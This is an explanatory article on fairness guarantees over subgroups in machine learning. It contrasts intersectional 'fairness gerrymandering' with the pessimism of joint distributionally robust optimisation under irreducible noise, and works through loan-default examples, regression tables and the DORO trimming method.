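# Gerrymandering in group fairness: how guarantees over many subgroups can make a model guard against noise

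## What is a fairness guarantee over subgroups, and what does gerrymandering mean here?

In machine learning, a fairness guarantee over subgroups limits how badly a model may perform for any one of many parts of a population. A bank's model might predict defaults well for applicants overall but poorly for self-employed women under thirty. A guarantee over subgroups keeps such errors within a stated tolerance for every group it covers. Its usefulness therefore depends on which groups are chosen, and that choice can go wrong in two different ways. Researchers have called both "gerrymandering", a term from politics for drawing electoral districts to fix the result.

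### Loss and luck in a loan decision

Suppose the bank's model forecasts each applicant's chance of default from income, debts and payment history. When the loan ends, the bank can compare the forecast with the outcome. The loss is the penalty for the forecast's error. A common choice is squared loss, which is the square of the difference between the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment) and the forecast.

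A hundred borrowers have identical files and a true chance of default of 20 per cent, and the model correctly forecasts 0.2 for each. Twenty default and eighty repay. The loss is 0.64 (0.8 squared) for each borrower who defaults and 0.04 (0.2 squared) for each who repays. These observed losses depend partly on chance. The expected loss is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, here 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. It is the same for all hundred borrowers because their files are identical. Statisticians call it the conditional risk and write it E[loss | X], where X stands for the features in the file.

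No model that sees only these files can expect to do better than 0.16. The reason appears in a decomposition that Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, set out for squared loss. They call people "observationally identical" if they share the same values on every recorded feature. The best forecast for such people is their average outcome, and the expected squared error of any forecast f(X) of an outcome Y splits into two parts:

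E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The variance term, or irreducible noise, is the spread of outcomes among people with identical observed features. It does not contain f, so a better algorithm cannot reduce it. The remaining term, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, is the distance between the forecast and the true average. In the loan example, the learning error is zero and the whole 0.16 is noise.

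Noise can be large even with rich data. Hundreds of researchers used records from a long-running American study to predict children's school grades at age 15. They had 12,942 features per child, gathered up to age nine, but the best model closed only 19 per cent of the gap between guessing the average and predicting perfectly. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families. One boy, Charles, had a grade average of 1.75 against a forecast of 3.15. He had been attending an online school that term from the basement, where he often played video games. No survey at age nine could have recorded these circumstances. Other causes could in principle have been recorded, such as the elderly neighbour who got a girl named Lola ready for school each morning. Noise is therefore "irreducible" only with the features at hand, and measuring something new can shrink it.

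### Why an average is not enough

The usual way to train a model is to choose the one with the lowest average loss on the training data, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A large group counts for more in that average than a small one, so ERM can favour a model that does worse on the small group. If nine tenths of the applicants have a loss of 0.10 and one tenth have a loss of 0.40, the average is 0.13. Lowering the majority's loss to 0.09 while raising the minority's to 0.45 reduces the average to 0.126, so ERM favours that change.

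A worst-group guarantee changes the target. Training now minimises the loss of whichever group fares worst:

minimise over models: the largest value of E[loss | group] over all groups in the set

This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). One can imagine an adversary who picks the group on which the current model does worst, after which the model has to improve on that group.

The recipe is straightforward when the bank has a short list of known groups, but often it has no such list. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) point out in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* that lenders in the United States may not ask loan applicants about race except to demonstrate compliance with anti-discrimination rules, and that in other settings privacy concerns keep such data out of the records. They therefore protect every subpopulation that makes up at least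 a minimum share, α, of the population, without naming any of them. For example, if no group making up at least a tenth of applicants can have an expected loss above 0.3, a minority of that size is protected even if the bank has no record of who belongs to it.

### Unfairness hidden at the intersections

Even where the records are complete, a short list of groups can mislead. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a small example that has become the standard one. Half of a population is black and half white, half are men and half women, and the two attributes are independent. A classifier accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rates are these:

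| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from black men, black women, white men and white women, and its classifier accepts all the black men and white women and rejects everyone else. The classifier satisfies statistical parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups, when an auditor checks race and gender separately. Comparing error rates does not reveal the difference between the intersections either. If half of the applicants in each of the four groups would default, the classifier accepts 50 per cent of the would-be defaulters of each race and each gender, even though it accepts all of them among black men and none among black women.

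Kearns and colleagues named this fairness gerrymandering. The margins of the table correspond to electoral districts, and the totals look balanced because of where the lines are drawn. This can happen without intent, since a training procedure constrained on race and on gender, but not on any finer subgroups, may produce such a classifier simply because it is accurate.

In the example, the acceptance rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for black women and white women. If rates are equal at every intersection, they must therefore be equal on each attribute, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes, citing the law of total probability. But rates that are equal on each attribute can still differ at the intersections, because opposite errors can cancel in the average.

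In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested whether this happens outside toy examples, using four datasets on crime, law students, school performance and income. They trained linear classifiers to equalise false positive rates across single attributes, then searched for subgroups with unequal rates. They often found substantial violations. Part of what such a search finds will be due to chance, because they measured the violations on the same records they had used for training, one dataset held only 396 people, and the search covered every group that a linear rule on the protected attributes could pick out.

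A disparity is harder to dismiss when it comes from a randomised experiment whose groups were fixed beforehand. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five language models scored about 361,000 invented résumés out of 100. The résumés had randomly assigned qualifications and names chosen to signal race and gender. GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, gave black women 0.379 points more than white men with the same qualifications, white women 0.223 more, and black men 0.303 less. Averaged over equal numbers of men and women, black candidates scored only about 0.07 points below white ones, so a comparison by race alone would have missed most of the penalty on black men.

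Kearns and colleagues propose requiring fairness over far more groups. Combining d yes-or-no attributes already gives 2^d groups, and they allow infinitely many as long as a sufficiently simple rule defines each one. They present this as a middle ground between the two main approaches, parity between a few large groups, which guarantees an individual very little, and fairness to each individual, which requires strong assumptions about the problem. Most later work has kept their meaning of "gerrymandering", and Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, still pair the term with intersectional fairness.

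### Groups made of bad luck

Duchi and colleagues use "gerrymandering" in a different sense. Among the hundred borrowers with identical files, the twenty who defaulted have an average observed loss of 0.64, four times the expected loss of 0.16 that all hundred share. If the bank has promised a low loss to every group of at least a fifth of its borrowers, including groups picked by looking at who defaulted (a guarantee known as joint DRO), then the twenty defaulters qualify as a protected group.

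To reduce their loss, the model has to raise its forecast for all hundred borrowers, because it cannot tell these twenty from the other eighty. The worst-off fifth does best at a forecast of 0.5, which gives every borrower a loss of 0.25 and raises the average loss from 0.16 to 0.25. The bank now treats a hundred fairly good risks as coin tosses, although the original forecast was right and unfair to nobody. Duchi and colleagues write that fair models can be "unreasonably pessimistic" because they protect minorities with a high observed loss, which can be an accident, when they should protect minorities with a high expected loss.

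They put "gerrymandering" in quotation marks and cite Kearns and colleagues for it, but use it for the opposite problem. Kearns and colleagues meant unfairness hidden at the intersections of groups, which goes unseen when a guarantee covers too few subgroups and can be cured by adding more. Here the word refers to the needless pessimism that arises when a guarantee covers too many. Kearns and colleagues had seen this danger too, remarking that any imperfect classifier could be accused of unfairness to exactly the people it misclassified, but they called it "overfitting". Adding subgroups to cure hidden unfairness moves a model towards pessimism, so the practical difficulty is knowing when to stop.

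### How chance can look like mistreatment

Noise takes different forms, which adds to that difficulty. A group can show a high loss for at least three reasons that involve chance, and each needs a different remedy.

The group of twenty defaulters was formed by collecting errors after the fact. Membership depends on the outcome, so nobody could have listed the members when the bank made its decision, and no rule based on their files will pick out next year's defaulters from among similar borrowers. Having more records does not help, because among a million borrowers with the same file, about two hundred thousand will default, and they too will have an observed loss of 0.64.

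By contrast, a gap in loss can persist for a fixed group whose outcomes are harder to predict. For example, if some applicants have so little credit history that the best available forecast for them is 0.5, their expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.16 for the borrowers above. It will be 0.25 again next year, so the gap is real even though it consists entirely of noise. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) mentions this kind of unequal noise as a commonly suspected source of unfairness.

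Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports on 50 million American consumers to other records and found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9 per cent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. They measured this by the area under the curve, which shows how well a score separates defaulters from people who repay. Fitting a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap, and nor did giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training. The contents of the credit files, such as how many loans and years of history they held, accounted for roughly half of the gap. The failure of reweighting matters here because a worst-group guarantee also works by shifting weight towards the group that is doing badly.

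Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, prove a general version. If two groups differ in noise, no model can equalise their expected losses without further information unless it adds error beyond what the best possible model would make. In practice this tends to mean doing worse for the group that is easier to predict. They recommend measuring more variables instead. Worst-group training can make things worse. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) shows that it tends to concentrate on the noisiest group, whether or not the model can predict that group any better. The gap is still harmful, and Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparities in loan approval by about half.

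Finally, a small group may look badly treated because the bank has few records for it. Here the group is fixed in advance and its expected loss may be ordinary, but the estimate is poor. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how fast groups shrink as attributes are combined. Three yes-or-no attributes, one with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities already make 2,592 intersections. Suppose a bank held ten records for each, and its classifier had a true error rate of 20 per cent in every group. By chance alone, about one group in eight, or over 300 groups, would show an error rate of 40 per cent or more.

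This problem affects both audits and training. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that standard metrics frequently flag violations that are essentially noise in small intersectional groups, while missing significant gaps in larger ones. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) extends the criticism to training methods, including DRO. It calls them "certainty-blind" because they penalise an observed gap equally whether it is based on ten cases or ten thousand.

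One early response was to give small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population before comparing it with the tolerance. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people fairness rules are meant to protect. At a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population has no protection, however badly the model does on it. Where possible, collecting more cases is better because it reduces the uncertainty about a small group. But it would not help the applicants with thin credit files unless the new data also included more information about each of them.

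*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different problem, in which the noise is in the records of who belongs to which group, not in the outcomes.

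## What goes wrong when every possible subgroup is protected?

Kearns and colleagues do not require fairness for every possible subgroup, because the people a classifier misclassifies are themselves a subgroup, and its error rate on them is 100 per cent. Where outcomes contain irreducible noise, every classifier makes some mistakes, so none could meet the requirement.

Setting a minimum group size makes the guarantee less demanding but does not solve the problem. Suppose a bank's classifier is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants. If the guarantee covers every group with at least 10 per cent of applicants, it covers the group of all misclassified applicants, whose error rate is 100 per cent. If the minimum is 20 per cent, it covers a group that combines them with an equal number of correctly classified applicants, and the error rate for that group is 50 per cent.

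Kearns and colleagues call this problem overfitting. It normally shrinks as data accumulate, and it does in their own method, because the groups are defined by simple rules on protected attributes and each group's error can be estimated accurately from a large sample. No sample is large enough if groups may be defined by the outcomes themselves. Requiring groups to depend only on features can also fail on a finite set of records. If no two applicants have the same file, an auditor can still single out the misclassified people by listing their files. Kearns and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method by Zhang and Neill, which audits all possible subgroups and so runs a severe risk of finding violations by chance.

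### Joint and marginal DRO

To separate the effect of outcome-based groups from the effect of small samples, it helps to imagine that the whole population is known. Call its distribution P. A group with distribution Q makes up at least a share α of the population if

P = a·Q + (1 − a)·Q′, for some a ≥ α and some remainder Q′

The population is a mix of the group and everyone else, so if the group makes up a fraction α of the population, any kind of case can be at most 1/α times as common in the group as it is overall.

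Duchi and colleagues distinguish two versions of the worst-group problem. In joint DRO, the adversary chooses a group of cases by their features X and outcomes Y together. In marginal DRO, it chooses by features alone, so the outcomes among people with the same features keep their usual proportions. For example, the adversary in marginal DRO can pick applicants with thin credit files, but it can't pick only the ones who later defaulted.

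- joint value = the largest E_Q[loss] over groups Q of pairs (X, Y)
- marginal value = the largest E_Q[E[loss | X]] over groups Q of features X

Each is a maximum over infinitely many groups, but each also has an equivalent form, known as its dual, which needs only a search over a single number η:

- joint value = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α)·E[(loss − η)₊] }
- marginal value = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α)·E[(E[loss | X] − η)₊] }

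Here (z)₊ stands for z if z is positive and for 0 otherwise.

The joint formula follows from a bound on each case's loss, which is at most η + (loss − η)₊ for any cut-off η. Within a group, each case has at most 1/α times its population weight, so no group's average loss can exceed η + (1/α)·E[(loss − η)₊]. The group made up of exactly the worst α share of cases reaches this bound when η is the loss that separates those cases from the rest. The same argument gives the marginal formula, with conditional risks in place of losses.

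The joint value is therefore the average of the worst α share of losses, which Duchi and Namkoong (2018) describe in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. In finance this average is called the conditional value at risk, a standard measure of how severe the bad outcomes are. The marginal value is the same average taken over conditional risks. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) let the user choose which attributes may define a group, and describe using both the features and the outcome as the most conservative choice.

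The joint and marginal values differ for the hundred borrowers with identical files. At α = 0.2, the joint value is the average loss of the twenty defaulters, 0.64. At α = 0.5, the worst-off half contains the twenty defaulters and thirty people who repaid, so the joint value is (20 × 0.64 + 30 × 0.04)/50 = 0.28. The marginal value is 0.16 in both cases, because all hundred have the same conditional risk and selecting borrowers by their files cannot change the average.

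The joint value is never smaller than the marginal value. An adversary who sees outcomes as well as features can still choose any group that features define, and has further options besides. The duals give the same answer. Marginal DRO averages a person's possible losses before applying the cut-off, so good luck offsets bad. Joint DRO applies the cut-off to each loss separately, which throws the good luck away:

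(E[loss | X] − η)₊ ≤ E[(loss − η)₊ | X]

If the features determine the outcome, each file has only one possible loss and the two values are equal. Duchi and colleagues write that the joint value is greater in all other cases, which is slightly too strong. At α = 1, for instance, both values equal the ordinary average, however noisy the outcomes are.

Joint DRO is easier to compute than marginal DRO. It only requires sorting the observed losses and averaging the worst ones, while marginal DRO requires estimating conditional risks, which are not observed.

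### When the loss only counts mistakes

Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Under this loss, joint DRO adds nothing to the usual goal of minimizing errors.

Suppose a classifier's error rate is e. If e is at least α, the adversary can fill a group of size α entirely with mistakes, and the worst-group error is 1. If e is smaller than α, the worst group contains all the mistakes and makes up the numbers with correct decisions, which gives an error rate of e/α. Together:

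worst-group error = min(1, e/α)

With α = 0.2, classifiers with error rates of 8, 10, 25 and 40 per cent have worst-group errors of 40, 50, 100 and 100 per cent. For error rates up to α, the formula only multiplies the rate by a constant, so the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-group error. Classifiers with error rates above α all have a worst-group error of 100 per cent.

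The formula does not depend on who bears the mistakes. Suppose two banks have classifiers that are each wrong about 10 per cent of applicants. At the first bank, repayment is slightly unpredictable, and the classifier is wrong about a tenth of every kind of applicant. At the second, it is wrong about every self-employed woman under thirty, a group that makes up 10 per cent of applicants, and right about everyone else. With α = 0.2, joint DRO assigns both banks a worst-group error of 50 per cent, while marginal DRO assigns 10 per cent to the first and 50 per cent to the second. A joint guarantee therefore cannot distinguish the mistreatment it was supposed to prevent from errors spread evenly across applicants.

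In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this result for a wider family of adversaries, who may reweight cases freely as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the old one. Zero-one loss takes only two values, so these adversaries can also only shift weight from correct decisions to mistakes. As long as the worst-case error is below 100 per cent, it ranks classifiers exactly as average error does. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) gave the formula min(1, e/α) and proved it directly in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. They call the result "very pessimistic" because it leaves robust training with nothing to improve.

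Developers seldom train on zero-one loss, which is hard to minimise because it jumps between 0 and 1. They train on smoother substitutes such as log loss, then judge the classifier by its error rate. Hu and colleagues show that this does not solve the problem. If the model can take any form and the population is known, then for several common losses there is a worst-case solution that makes the same yes-or-no decisions as the most accurate classifier. For restricted models, robust training is equivalent, in a certain sense, to ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. On all eight datasets they tested, robust training had a higher average error than ordinary training, with increases ranging from 0.1 percentage points on census data to 5.6 on satellite images.

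Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each case independently, which lets it put more weight wherever the loss is high. This can happen without noise. If each set of features has exactly one correct label, as Zhai and colleagues assume, the formula min(1, e/α) also applies to marginal DRO, because the features are enough to identify everyone who was misclassified.

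Zhai and colleagues propose getting round the result by choosing at random between several classifiers. They imagine five classifiers, each 90 per cent accurate, with at least four of the five right about every case. Each classifier is wrong about every case in its worst tenth. If the bank draws one of the five at random for each applicant, nobody faces more than a 20 per cent chance of a mistake, and the expected error of the worst tenth falls to 20 per cent. The average error is still 10 per cent, so the bank makes just as many mistakes as before, but the risk is spread over half the applicants. The method also works only if the classifiers err on different people, and five classifiers that use the same uninformative files may well err on the same ones.

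### How a 90 per cent chance becomes a coin toss

When the model outputs probabilities, joint DRO does change the result, usually for the worse. Suppose that all applicants have identical files and that 90 per cent of them repay. The bank forecasts that each applicant will repay with probability p and scores the forecast by log loss, which is −ln p for someone who repays and −ln(1 − p) for someone who defaults. The loss is small when the forecast gave a high probability to what happened, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

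The average loss is

0.9 × (−ln p) + 0.1 × (−ln(1 − p))

and it is lowest at p = 0.9, where it equals 0.325. Marginal DRO chooses the same forecast for every α, because with identical files all groups have the same conditional risk.

In joint DRO, the adversary can choose by outcome. As long as p is above 0.5, defaulters have the higher loss, so the adversary puts all of them into the group. They are 10 per cent of the population, so in a group of size α (for α of at least 0.1) their share is 0.1/α. The model then has to minimise

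(1 − 0.1/α) × (−ln p) + (0.1/α) × (−ln(1 − p))

This has the same form as the average loss, with the group's repayment rate in place of the population's, and it is lowest at p = 1 − 0.1/α. The forecast cannot fall below 0.5, however. If it did, the people who repaid would have the higher loss, and the adversary would switch to a group made up entirely of them. The joint DRO forecast is therefore

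p = max(0.5, 1 − 0.1/α)

| Minimum group size α | Largest share of defaulters in a group | Joint DRO forecast | Average loss of that forecast | Average loss at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.475 | 0.325 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.325 |

At α = 0.2, which is not an extreme setting, the model's forecasts reflect none of the information in the data. It forecasts a 50% chance of repayment for people who repay nine times out of ten, and its average loss is more than twice what it could be. Squared loss leads to the same forecasts, so the hundred borrowers in the earlier example also received forecasts of 0.5.

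At α = 0.2, the guarantee reduces the loss of the worst-off fifth from 1.204 to 0.693, as the bank wanted. But this doesn't help the defaulters in that group, because everyone else gets the same lower forecast. If the bank lends to anyone with at least an 85 per cent chance of repayment, it approves every applicant at the accurate forecast of 0.9 and rejects every applicant at 0.8. If its threshold is 50 per cent, its decisions stay the same until the forecast reaches exactly 0.5. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that robust training can leave yes-or-no decisions unchanged.

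The formula means that, under log loss, joint DRO chooses the least certain forecast that would be correct for some group of the permitted size. Suppose 10 per cent of a population default. A group made up of half the population can include all the defaulters and so have a default rate of 20 per cent, which becomes the forecast. If the permitted size is a fifth of the population, the forecast rises to 50 per cent.

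Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, describe the same effect in a model that assigns probabilities to sentences. Their toy population has six sentences, four from news and two from reviews. News makes up 90 per cent of the text, and one of the six sentences is ungrammatical and extremely rare. Ordinary training gives little probability to the reviews, which is a weakness if someone later uses the model on reviews. Protecting every set of sentences, with a low enough α, makes all six equally probable. This raises the probability of the ungrammatical sentence along with that of the reviews. An adversary who looks only at the loss cannot tell whether a sentence is rare because few reviews were collected or because nobody writes that way.

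### How noise can crowd out a real minority

Joint DRO does damage in the 90 per cent example because the noise is lopsided. Nine people repay for each one who defaults, so the model can reduce its worst losses by shifting its predictions toward default. With symmetric noise, no such shift helps, and joint DRO may be harmless. Duchi and Namkoong consider a linear regression in which the straight line is the correct model and the noise around it is symmetric with a single peak. Moving the line away from the truth makes large errors more likely at every point, so the true line is best for the worst-off share of cases as well as on average. Robust and ordinary training therefore have the same ideal solution, though the robust estimate may be less precise in a finite sample.

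They also give a case in which joint DRO succeeds. Several groups have different average outcomes but the same normally distributed noise, and the model must use one estimate for everybody. As α approaches zero, the joint DRO estimate approaches the point that minimises the largest distance to any group's average. It does this without data on who belongs to which group, which is what its supporters want from it.

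That success depends on the groups having equal noise, as a regression example from Duchi and colleagues shows. A minority of 15 per cent has x spread evenly between −1 and 0, and its outcome is exactly y = −x. The majority of 85 per cent has x spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its outcome is y = x + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a single line through the origin, ŷ = θx, and the loss is the absolute error. A slope of −1 predicts the minority perfectly, but a slope of 1 is best for the majority, so no θ is best for both groups.

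If u is the distance of x from zero, a minority member's loss is (1 + θ)u for slopes θ between −1 and 1. Since u averages one half, the minority's average loss is (1 + θ)/2. A majority member's loss is |(1 − θ)u + ε|. The majority's average loss is lowest at θ = 1, where only the noise remains and the loss averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. As the slope falls, this average rises slowly at first, to 0.83 at θ = 0.5 and 0.92 at θ = 0.

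The table gives the average losses at the slopes that different training goals select, calculated from this description of the data.

| Slope θ | Selected by | Minority | Majority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Joint DRO, α = 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.94 | Joint DRO, α = 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.73 | Joint DRO, α = 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.66 | Average-loss training | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
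| 0.63 | Equal average loss for the two groups | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.38 | Marginal DRO, α = 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.18 | Marginal DRO, α = 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | Marginal DRO, α close to 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Joint DRO leaves the minority worse off than average-loss training, which has no mechanism to protect it. Even with α set to the minority's true share of 15 per cent, joint DRO raises the minority's loss to 0.86, from 0.83 under average-loss training. A smaller α, which makes the protection stricter, raises the loss further.

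This happens because, at α = 0.05 and the slope that joint DRO selects, about 95 per cent of the worst-off group are majority members who happened to have a large ε. The model cannot predict ε, but it can reduce these people's losses a little by fitting the majority's line more closely, which moves it away from the minority. At these slopes, a minority member's loss can never exceed 2, whereas noise alone raises the losses of nearly 4 per cent of the population above 2. When α is smaller than that share, the worst-off group contains no minority members, and joint DRO selects the slope that is best for the majority alone.

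One form of DRO concentrates training on the highest losses. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness methods for incomplete data, describes it as "effectively concentrating on the most disadvantaged groups", which is accurate only if disadvantage, rather than noise, is the main source of high loss.

Duchi and colleagues draw the same lesson about joint DRO from their example, but two of the slopes they quote need correcting. The average loss over everyone is lowest near θ = 0.66, not at θ = 1 as they state, which is the best slope for the majority alone. Moving away from 1 raises the majority's loss very little at first, while the minority's loss falls steadily. At 0.66 the two groups' losses are already almost equal, so average-loss training neglects the minority much less than they suggest. The two groups' average losses are equal at θ = 0.63, but they place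 the most uniform performance near θ = 0 and describe the losses there as similar, when they are 0.50 and 0.92. A slope close to 0 is right only for someone who wants to protect very small groups.

The best slope depends on group size because marginal DRO protects whichever values of x have the highest conditional risk, not the minority specifically. Those values lie far from zero on both sides. At α = 0.15 and a slope of 0.38, the worst-off group consists of minority members with x below about −0.66 and majority members with x above about 0.88, and the majority makes up about two thirds of the group. Noise still has an influence because marginal DRO averages out each person's luck but not the noise that all majority members share. That noise is part of the majority's conditional risk, which no slope can bring below 0.80.

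## Does this happen on real data, and does discarding the worst-fitted cases cure it?

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tried joint DRO on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used here to predict who will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 records using each of three methods: average-loss training, joint DRO, and the related χ²-DRO, which limits how uneven the adversary's weights may be overall instead of capping the weight of each case. They compared accuracy for white defendants, defendants of other races, men and women.

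Both DRO methods were less accurate than average-loss training, both on average and for the worst-off group. Their accuracy also fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next, even though their loss fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues concluded that the optimisation was working and that the problem was in the data.

To check, they trained a model with average-loss training, deleted the 200 records with the highest loss, and repeated the process on the rest. Five rounds removed 1,000 records and left 4,049. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable when trained on the remaining records. They then flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random. Average-loss training was barely affected, but the DRO methods lost accuracy and became unstable again. The label-flipping test is better evidence than the deletion test, because deleting the hardest fifth of a dataset would make it easier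 for almost any method.

Most of the deleted records were probably accurate, although Zhai and colleagues call them outliers, which suggests faulty data. Average-loss training is right about only 69 per cent of defendants in COMPAS, so a model of that quality would misclassify roughly 1,550 of the 5,049. The 1,000 deleted records probably belong mostly to people who did not behave as one would reasonably have predicted, such as someone with a long criminal record who did not reoffend. If so, joint DRO was doing on real data what it did to the hundred borrowers with identical files, though the experiment cannot distinguish chance outcomes from recording errors.

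### Trimming first, then protecting

Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), assumes that a share ε of the training data is bad:

P_train = (1 − ε)·P + ε·P̃

Here P is the clean population and P̃ can be anything at all. Nobody knows which records come from P̃, so DORO treats the ones with the highest loss as suspects. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of cases and compute the loss of each.
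2. Sort the losses and set aside the share ε with the highest.
3. Apply DRO to the rest, which for joint DRO means averaging the worst α share of the remaining losses.
4. Adjust the model slightly to reduce that average.

DORO's best settings for CelebA, a set of 162,770 photographs of faces in which the model has to recognise blond hair, were ε = 0.005 and α = 0.2 with batches of 400. At each step, DORO sets aside the two photographs with the highest loss, trains on the next 80 or so and ignores the rest. A photograph that it sets aside can still be used in training later if its loss falls.

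Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the worst-off group's accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Joint DRO | Joint DRO with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 |
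| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 |

Trimming helps most clearly on CelebA, where it recovers most of the average accuracy lost under joint DRO and also helps the worst-off group. On COMPAS, the trimmed model is only 0.3 points more accurate for that group than a model trained on average loss. On CivilComments, the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap for joint DRO with and without trimming. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO improves both average and worst-group accuracy on every dataset, but when applied to χ²-DRO on CelebA, it lowered the average from 83.9 to 82.2 per cent and raised worst-group accuracy by well under the margin of error.

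Trimming also made training somewhat steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between passes fell from 21.5 points to 16.8, still about twice the 8.6 points for average-loss training. None of these figures measures pessimism directly, because a model can hedge its forecasts without changing its decisions.

### Two parameters that nobody knows

The guarantees for DORO require ε to be at least as large as the true share of bad records, but accuracy suffers if ε is much larger. The best ε was 0.2 on COMPAS (with α = 0.5), 0.01 on CivilComments (α = 0.1) and 0.005 on CelebA (α = 0.2). On COMPAS, this means setting aside a fifth of all defendants at every training step, which does much more than remove clerical errors.

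A developer also cannot simply set α to the size of the smallest group to be protected. The smallest group in CelebA makes up less than 1 per cent of the photographs, but the trimmed methods did best at α = 0.25 in one comparison.

Zhai and colleagues chose both parameters by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy. They also used group labels in a validation set to decide which version of each model to keep. This is a serious limitation, since joint DRO is meant for cases where nobody knows the groups. On CelebA, when they instead kept the version with the highest average accuracy, the trimmed model's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2 to 45.4 per cent, about the same as average-loss training (45.8). Choosing by the lowest joint DRO loss, with or without trimming, gave even worse results. They note that no selection rule without group information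 can be provably better than choosing the highest average accuracy, by the theorem of Hu and colleagues.

### When trimming removes the minority

A neglected minority has high losses too, and trimming can remove it along with the errors. Suppose a bank has 1,000 records. Of these, 950 are majority borrowers with correct outcomes, 40 belong to a minority, and 10 are majority borrowers whose outcomes a clerk entered wrongly. The bank is choosing between model A, which suits the majority, and model B, which is a compromise. Their losses are:

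| | 950 majority records | 40 minority records | 10 wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With α = 0.1, joint DRO compares the worst tenth of the records that remain after trimming.

| Share trimmed | Worst tenth under A | Worst tenth under B | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.29 | B |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.24 | B |
| 3% | 0.25 | 0.22 | B |
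| 4% | 0.17 | 0.21 | A |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |

Without trimming, joint DRO protects the minority by choosing B. Trimming 5 per cent of the records sets aside all 40 minority records and all 10 wrong ones. A fits the remaining records very well, so DRO now chooses A, and the minority's loss is three times what it would be under B. Average-loss training also chooses A, so trimming has removed the protection DRO was meant to provide.

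Knowing the exact number of errors does not solve the problem. If the bank trims the worst-fitted 1 per cent under model A, it removes ten minority borrowers and keeps every wrong record, because the model fits the minority even worse than it fits the errors. The bank still makes the right choice here, but only because 30 minority borrowers remain.

Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem using the same data. Suppose one model has a loss of 0 on 98 per cent of the data and 1 on the other 2 per cent, while another has a loss of 0.1 everywhere. If the 2 per cent are real people, the worst tenth has an average loss of 0.2 under the first model and 0.1 under the second, so the second is better. If the 2 per cent are errors, the first model is perfect and the second is worse by 0.1. The data are identical in both cases, so whichever model a method picks, it will be wrong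 in one case. They use this argument to show that DORO's worst-case error grows with ε at the slowest rate possible. The argument also implies that whoever sets ε is deciding, without evidence from the losses, how many people to treat as mistakes.

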